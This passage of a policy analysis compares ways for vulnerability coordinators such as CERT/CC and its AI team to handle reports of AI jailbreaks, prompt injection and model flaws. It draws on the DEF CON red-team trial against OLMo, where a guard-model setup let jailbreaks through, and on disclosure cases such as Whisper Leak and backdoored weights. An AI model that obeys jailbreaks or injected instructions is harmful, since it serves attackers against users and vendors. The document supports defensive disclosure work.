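The best argument for a single process is the outcome-oriented view that Piao and colleagues describe, that harm matters more than mechanism. If an attacker steals patient records, the hospital needs someone to stop the leak and warn other hospitals, whichever kind of flaw let the attacker in. CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability, which Spring and colleagues used in their thought experiment, supports this view because it doesn't require anyone to find a faulty line of code before opening a case.

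Connected devices also provide a precedent. They too were new and hard to patch, and CERT/CC handles them through its ordinary process. CERT/CC first wrote its list of common challenges in vulnerability analysis for these devices, after a study in 2014 and 2015, and later recognised that many of the same challenges arise in AI systems.

Using the same rules for testing and closing cases is harder to defend. An analyst used to software bugs may reject a jailbreak that fails on the first few attempts, or close the case when the vendor blocks one prompt. A single process also doesn't cover harm that occurs without an attacker. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) cites two incidents in which lawyers filed court briefs containing case law that a chatbot had invented. This harmed the clients and the court, but nobody had exploited a vulnerability. A CSIRT could reasonably decline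 such reports, but somebody else would then have to take them.

### Shared intake at CERT/CC

The Software Engineering Institute takes reports of attacks on AI systems through the same CERT/CC web form as reports of software vulnerabilities, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*. Specialists from the institute's AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) then work on the AI cases.

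AISIRT started in August 2023 and became fully operational that October. Infosecurity Magazine lists its four components: incident response, tools for discovering AI vulnerabilities, a framework for managing them, and a service that tracks the wider situation. The team's lead must be able to explain technical findings to the people affected, and the team can call in outside specialists. Its remit also includes flaws that lead to joint "cyber-AI" attacks, a description that fits most mixed reports. McIlvenny expected at least 20% of the structure to change.

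The main advantage of shared intake is that the same team can keep a report when its category changes. If an apparent jailbreak turns out to be a missing permission check, the case number, the contacts and the publication date stay the same. CERT/CC can also look for the same problem in other vendors' products and use CVE IDs and vulnerability notes to reach those vendors. McIlvenny told Carnegie Mellon University that a reporter may find a problem in one system without checking whether other vendors share it. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, similarly calls universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests, "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs".

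There is little public evidence of how well this works. The Software Engineering Institute does not appear to have published AISIRT's caseload or a breakdown by layer. CERT/CC's vulnerability notes cover both kinds of flaw, but they omit the reports that staff declined, so counting the notes would not show what share of reports concerned each kind. AISIRT's published lessons come from its own leaders and cover only its first months.

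Other national CSIRTs have published even less about how they organise this work. INCIBE put Millie's prompt injection and its privacy leak in one advisory, which suggests that Spain uses the same process for both, but a single advisory can't show who analysed each flaw.

### A separate process for flaws

In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed a separate process because machine-learning models are expected to make mistakes. A report that a spam filter missed one email is nearly useless to the vendor, but a report that explains an easy way to get any email past the filter is valuable. Coordinators therefore need a way to distinguish an ordinary error from a flaw, which Cattell and colleagues define as unexpected behaviour outside the model's "defined intent and scope".

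The vendor sets out that intent and scope in a model card, a public document about what the model is for and how well it works. One of their examples is a malware detector with a promised false positive rate of 0.001. A customer who scans 10,000 harmless files should expect about ten false alarms, so a report of ten does not describe a flaw, but a report of 100 might if the customer did not cherry-pick the files.

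The process has four steps:

1. The finder submits sample inputs and outputs and argues that they violate the model card.
2. The vendor checks whether the samples support the claim.
3. The vendor decides whether the behaviour is in scope and violates the stated intent, and can ask for more data.
4. If the vendor rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at the vendor's confidential data.

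Accepted reports would go into a new public list, Common Flaws and Exposures (CFE), modelled on the CVE list. The system would keep the samples and rerun them periodically, because a flaw that disappears from one version of a model can return in the next.

The independent panel is the most attractive part of the proposal because the vendor of a hosted model is often the only one who can verify a flaw, and it decides whether to acknowledge the flaw. The process could also accept reports of bias and other problems that CERT/CC would turn away.

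The model card is a weaker basis because the vendor writes it. Vendors can use the scope section to exclude known problems that they don't intend to fix, or can't fix, within a year. A vendor that promises very little would have few flaws when measured against its model card. CERT/CC's definition is harder to avoid this way, since it includes implicit security policies. Cattell and colleagues partly address the problem with a "common use" clause, which would bring a popular use into scope even if the vendor had not planned for it.

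A separate list would also make chains of vulnerabilities harder to follow. Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys told the CVE Program's July forum that CVE data should show more clearly how vulnerabilities combine. If the prompt injection were in the CFE list and the command execution in the CVE list, readers would have to connect records in two systems.

### The trial at DEF CON

Cattell and others tried parts of the process at Generative Red Team 2, an event at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024. Participants looked for ways that OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, violated its model card. The organisers had deliberately included claims in the card that no model could meet. Over two days, 495 people submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

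Reviewers judged whether each flaw was significant, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the documentation. McGregor and colleagues compare each decision to a small peer review. The reviewers began with quick checks to save time, and sent most reports back at that stage. They most often rejected reports for giving one example of a known type of failure instead of showing a systematic flaw.

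During the event, reviewers introduced $50 payments for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for systematic flaws. Participants then mass-produced jailbreaks, so at the end of the first day the reviewers stopped paying $50 for them. One security engineer found this frustrating but learned to build stronger evidence and eventually earned $2,350. A coordinator could get similar improvements by sending finders an example of a good report, without paying anyone.

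Another participant, a policy researcher, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong. The organisers responded by adding a sentence to the model card that ruled out this use. That helps a company deciding whether to build a legal service on OLMo, but not someone who has never read the card, because the model still gives the same answers.

The trial did not test the independent panel, because the reviewers came from OLMo's developer and its partner, the UL Research Institutes. The reviewers also had two advantages that coordinators rarely have: the software logged every prompt and answer, so finders couldn't hide failed attempts, and the reviewers could talk to finders in person.

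AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, which Cattell wrote before the results were in, presents its process as the minimum change needed to reuse the CVE system for machine learning. In *We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security*, he later concluded that handling reports against a documented "contract" of this kind "doesn't scale". One report might expose a gap in a test and require changes to the test and the model card but not the model, while another might require changes to the test and the model. He still wants a public reporting system for AI, but with a shared catalogue of uses and restrictions so that each vendor doesn't have to invent its own.

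### NVIDIA's argument about CVE IDs

NVIDIA's proposal covers only one part of disclosure, the assignment of CVE IDs. NVIDIA argues that these IDs belong to the frameworks and applications that load and use models, and almost never to the models themselves. It sorts the issues for which people propose model CVEs into three groups: ordinary bugs in the surrounding software; tampering with weights or training data, which NVIDIA would mostly leave to supply chain security; and statistical behaviour, such as memorising training data or being susceptible to jailbreaks.

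NVIDIA suggests asking two questions about any proposed ID for a model:

- Has the model failed at its intended inference function in a way that violates a security property?
- Is the problem unique to this model, so that an ID would help users find and fix it?

Its answer to both is almost always no. It compares the model to the database in an SQL injection attack, because both work as designed and the application should have stopped the hostile input.

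The analogy works well for MS-Agent, where ModelScope could repair the command filter whatever the model did, but less well for prompt injection in general. A developer can prevent most SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately. Language models read instructions and data as one stream of text, so an application has no equally reliable way to keep them apart.

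NVIDIA also proposes differential privacy as a "system level" remedy for models that leak training data. But developers usually apply it during training, by adding noise that limits how much the model can learn from any one record. That changes the model's weights, so the remedy is at the model level.

NVIDIA would make an exception for poisoned weights and allow an ID for them, although it thinks checks on where data and weights came from are often better. But a backdoored model also computes its output as it was trained to. The exception makes sense only because users can replace the bad file, which suggests that NVIDIA's test of whether an ID would help users is much more useful than its test of whether the model has failed.

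NVIDIA also relies on the narrower definition of "vulnerability", but the CVE Program's current rules also include CERT/CC's broader wording. This weakens the claim that model behaviour falls outside the definition. It does not weaken the practical claim that many CVE IDs for model behaviour would be useless.

NVIDIA distributes models, so it would benefit from a rule that exempted them from CVE IDs. However, it also distributes software for running models, which would remain fully subject to CVE IDs under its argument. Its commercial interest is a reason to check the argument carefully, but does not refute it.

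### What users could do without an ID

Users who are told about a flaw in a hosted model could stop sending it sensitive data, turn off a risky tool or change provider, even though they have no patch to install.

Whisper Leak is a side-channel attack in which an eavesdropper guesses the topic of an encrypted chat from the size and timing of the data packets. The researchers notified 28 providers in June 2025. According to *Whisper Leak* (2025), OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had deployed defences by October, while other providers declined and several never answered. The paper's account of the disclosure doesn't name the providers that declined, so customers of any provider other than those four can't tell from it whether their provider is still vulnerable.

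CERT/CC's vulnerability notes already list each vendor's status, which would answer that question better than a CVE ID, since an ID alone would not answer it. Even if NVIDIA is right about IDs for hosted models, that would not be a reason for coordinators to ignore the flaws.

NVIDIA's argument is weaker for models that people download. Suppose a developer releases weights that reproduce a hospital's patient records in response to a certain prompt. An application can filter the answer, but an attacker can run the same weights without the filter. The developer has to withdraw the file and release a retrained model, and operators have to find and delete their old copies. NVIDIA would class the leak as normal model behaviour, yet an ID would help users identify the specific file and replace it, which is what NVIDIA wants an ID to do.

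No application has a filter that catches every jailbreak of a hosted chatbot, and giving jailbreaks IDs wouldn't supply one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. They argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods block a whole class of attacks using only a few examples. Even if such fixes don't last as long as they expect, someone first has to send the company the examples.

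### Whether an identifier leads to a fix

A team of Cambridge security researchers who blog at Light Blue Touchpaper found two related attacks that offer a rough comparison. Trojan Source uses invisible characters to make the program code a person sees differ from the code that the compiler processes. Bad Characters uses similar tricks to mislead software that processes human language.

Trojan Source received a CVE ID. Schneier (2021) writes in *Hiding Vulnerabilities in Source Code* that many makers of compilers, code editors and repositories added defences during a 99-day embargo. By contrast, Piao and colleagues write that most providers of the affected language models had not fixed Bad Characters when its finders wrote about the response.

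The CVE ID may not have caused this contrast, although people who want IDs for model flaws could cite it. Makers of compilers and code editors were more used to security reports than the companies with language models, and could respond by adding a warning about suspicious characters. The language model companies could also have made a routine software change, removing invisible characters before the text reached the model. The difficulty of retraining therefore can't explain their slow response, which shows that a model vendor may neglect even an easy repair.

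A vulnerability ID seems most useful when customers have to act themselves, and much less useful for putting pressure on a vendor. SGLang's CVE-2026-7301 has an ID but apparently still no fix. OpenAI mitigated Time Bandit on its own servers, without users having to look up a version number.

Vulnerability IDs affect which problems organisations notice. Cisco Talos' *Patch, track, repeat* counted 330 CVE records with AI-related keywords for 2025, up from 168 for 2024. It warns that this data does not capture jailbreaks or false information that a model makes up. A manager who plans staffing from such a count could easily assign too few people to model-behaviour flaws.

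### Telling the layers apart at intake

A separate process requires somebody to choose a queue before the investigation begins, and the DEF CON trial shows how easily they could choose wrongly. OLMo came with WildGuard, a second model that checks for harmful requests. The organisers expected the two models together to refuse these requests reliably, and most participants tried to get around the refusals.

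While processing the reports, McGregor and colleagues discovered that the event's setup was more permissive than they had expected. When WildGuard flagged a request, the software sent it back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, rather than inserting a refusal itself, so OLMo could still comply. This made jailbreaks easier, and a developer could have changed the setup without retraining either model. Participants couldn't see the setup, so they had no reason to report a configuration problem. Under a two-queue system, their reports would have gone to the model specialists, and a software engineer might never have looked at them.

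Experienced staff have trouble too. In Federal News Network's *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question*, Touhill said that AI systems have so many parts that even telling an attack from a defect takes great skill. The product also makes a difference. Cattell and colleagues note that a prompt injection may not matter in a basic chatbot but does in one with access to email or a calendar.

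Better criteria would help. Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) call for clear standards on how to classify AI-specific weaknesses and fit them into existing vulnerability management in *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, a report from the research organisation RAND. But even with better criteria, analysts cannot classify a report with certainty when the answer depends on a setting that only the vendor can see. They should be able to start with a provisional label and change it later, which is much easier if both kinds of report are in the same case system.

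Coordinators also risk spending too long on classifying a flaw. Chris Nims of Capital One told the July forum that engineers can spend more time debating whether a vulnerability is exploitable than they would need to fix it. If an application's maker can block an attack today, the coordinator should ask the maker to do so before classifying the flaw.

### Whether a separate queue would be neglected

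Many AI companies already send reports of model behaviour to a separate channel, and some of these channels work badly. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper found a universal jailbreak in a model from xAI, now SpaceXAI. The company's security programme directs reports about models to a safety email address, so he emailed his report there. He included screenshots of several harmful answers, one with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

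Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried Google's feedback tools. They could label an answer as unsafe but couldn't describe the method that produced it, and they received no acknowledgement. They suspect that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from replying, since a record that a company knew of a danger could help someone prove negligence. This is plausible, but they have no direct evidence that it explains any particular failure to reply. They are not neutral observers, because they campaign for a new reporting system and one of them was the finder in the SpaceXAI case.

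Barton-Cooper and Gleave's own comparison of two Anthropic programmes suggests that separation alone is not the cause. For jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, finders must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and may not reveal even resolved flaws without permission. For cyberattack jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, anyone can submit a report without such an agreement, publish after coordinating the date, and tell other affected vendors. Anthropic set up the cyber programme after the US government suspended access to the model, reportedly over its cyber capabilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure caused the difference.

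A coordinator can apply some of that pressure by setting a publication date. It can also do this from a separate queue, but only if the queue has enough staff to meet the date. A specialist queue with two analysts could stop when one is ill and the other is on holiday, while staff in a common system could at least send reminders and publish a basic note.

Confidentiality agreements are a problem whichever arrangement a coordinator chooses. A finder who has signed one may be unable to share a jailbreak with other companies whose models have the same flaw. In the Trojan Source disclosure, Light Blue Touchpaper's *Talking Trojan* (2022) found a similar conflict between commercial bug bounties and platforms that coordinate many vendors. Coordinators should therefore ask early whether a finder has signed an agreement, and advise those who haven't to read the terms before accepting a reward.

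Britain's authorities support dedicated programmes, at least at the companies that develop models. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute (AISI) discussed them in a joint post in 2025, which AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* describes as an attempt to adapt vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards. Professional Security reports that the two bodies started from the NCSC's Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit and developed principles for "safeguard bypass" bounty and disclosure programmes. The principles draw partly on AISI's experience of judging a public contest to attack AI agents.

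Under the principles described in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, a developer should define the scope clearly, deal with known weaknesses before launch, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. The NCSC and AISI also warn that triage could take a lot of work and that a programme does not automatically make a model safer. They leave open how companies should work together on attacks that succeed against several models. A coordinator is best suited to organising that joint work, which a new programme at each company won't do.

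Barton-Cooper and Gleave would give this work to an independent clearinghouse that would grade jailbreaks consistently, notify all affected developers at once, set a limited period of secrecy and publish statistics on how long fixes take. They model it on CERT/CC and regard FLARE-AI's link to CERT/CC as a first step. Expanding CERT/CC's service would probably be quicker than building a second one, provided CERT/CC had enough specialists and could handle dangerous material securely.

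### What coordinators can afford

The CVE Program's forum on 30 July 2026 gives some idea of how stretched coordinators are. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered. Of those who answered a poll about their work, 49% received or validated reports and 44% assigned or published CVE IDs. Some described getting at least ten times as many reports as before. The CVE Program's summary identifies triage as the main bottleneck and mentions burnout many times.

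These figures need caution because people with a growing backlog were probably more likely to attend, and the organisers treated the poll as a trial run. A minority reported no meaningful change. The forum was mostly about ordinary bugs that AI tools had found, not flaws in AI models. But the same people would often have to handle both, and a coordinator with a backlog of software bugs has little time to run a jailbreak prompt 50 times.

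Some participants had created separate queues for reports that finders submit with AI's help. This divides reports by how somebody found the flaw, not by where the flaw is. An AI tool can find a memory leak in Ollama, and a person can find a jailbreak by hand. A queue called "AI reports" could easily receive both without making either easier to handle, so a coordinator that creates one should define carefully which reports belong in it.

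Staffing a fully separate process would be expensive. If a thorough review of a flaw report took two hours, the 200 reports from DEF CON would have taken one person 400 hours, or ten weeks. Quick initial checks reduced that work, but the remaining reports sometimes required knowledge that CSIRTs seldom have. For example, reviewers had to decide whether a chemical formula was dangerous, and they consulted experts on the legal system. McGregor and colleagues suggest that a company unable to judge reports about a particular use of its model should consider prohibiting that use. A coordinator can't prohibit uses of a model, but it can decline reports outside its expertise and refer them elsewhere.

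AI tools may save some time. Forum participants used them to reproduce flaws, draft CVE records and find contacts at vendors. Repeated runs of a jailbreak prompt should also be fairly easy to automate, but a person still has to judge whether borderline answers are harmful.

Shared intake is the most realistic choice for most national CSIRTs. They already have an intake form, a case system and vendor contacts, so the main extra cost is specialist staff. A small CSIRT could consult a university or another country's team instead of hiring its own specialists. It could accept model-behaviour reports when the flaw violates a security policy and either affects several vendors or could cause serious harm. It could refer complaints about bias or invented legal citations to the developer or an incident database.

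A coordinator could also use the best parts of Coordinated Flaw Disclosure without adopting a second list. Finders can submit every attempt, including the failures, and the coordinator can keep the samples and ask the vendor to rerun them when the model changes. An appeal panel would be harder to arrange, but several CSIRTs could share one.

The number of specialists this would take is unknown. If the Software Engineering Institute published how many reports AISIRT receives, the share at each layer and the hours each kind takes, other CSIRTs could use those figures to plan. A team that gets five jailbreak reports a year needs an expert it can call, but a team that gets 500 may need a separate queue.
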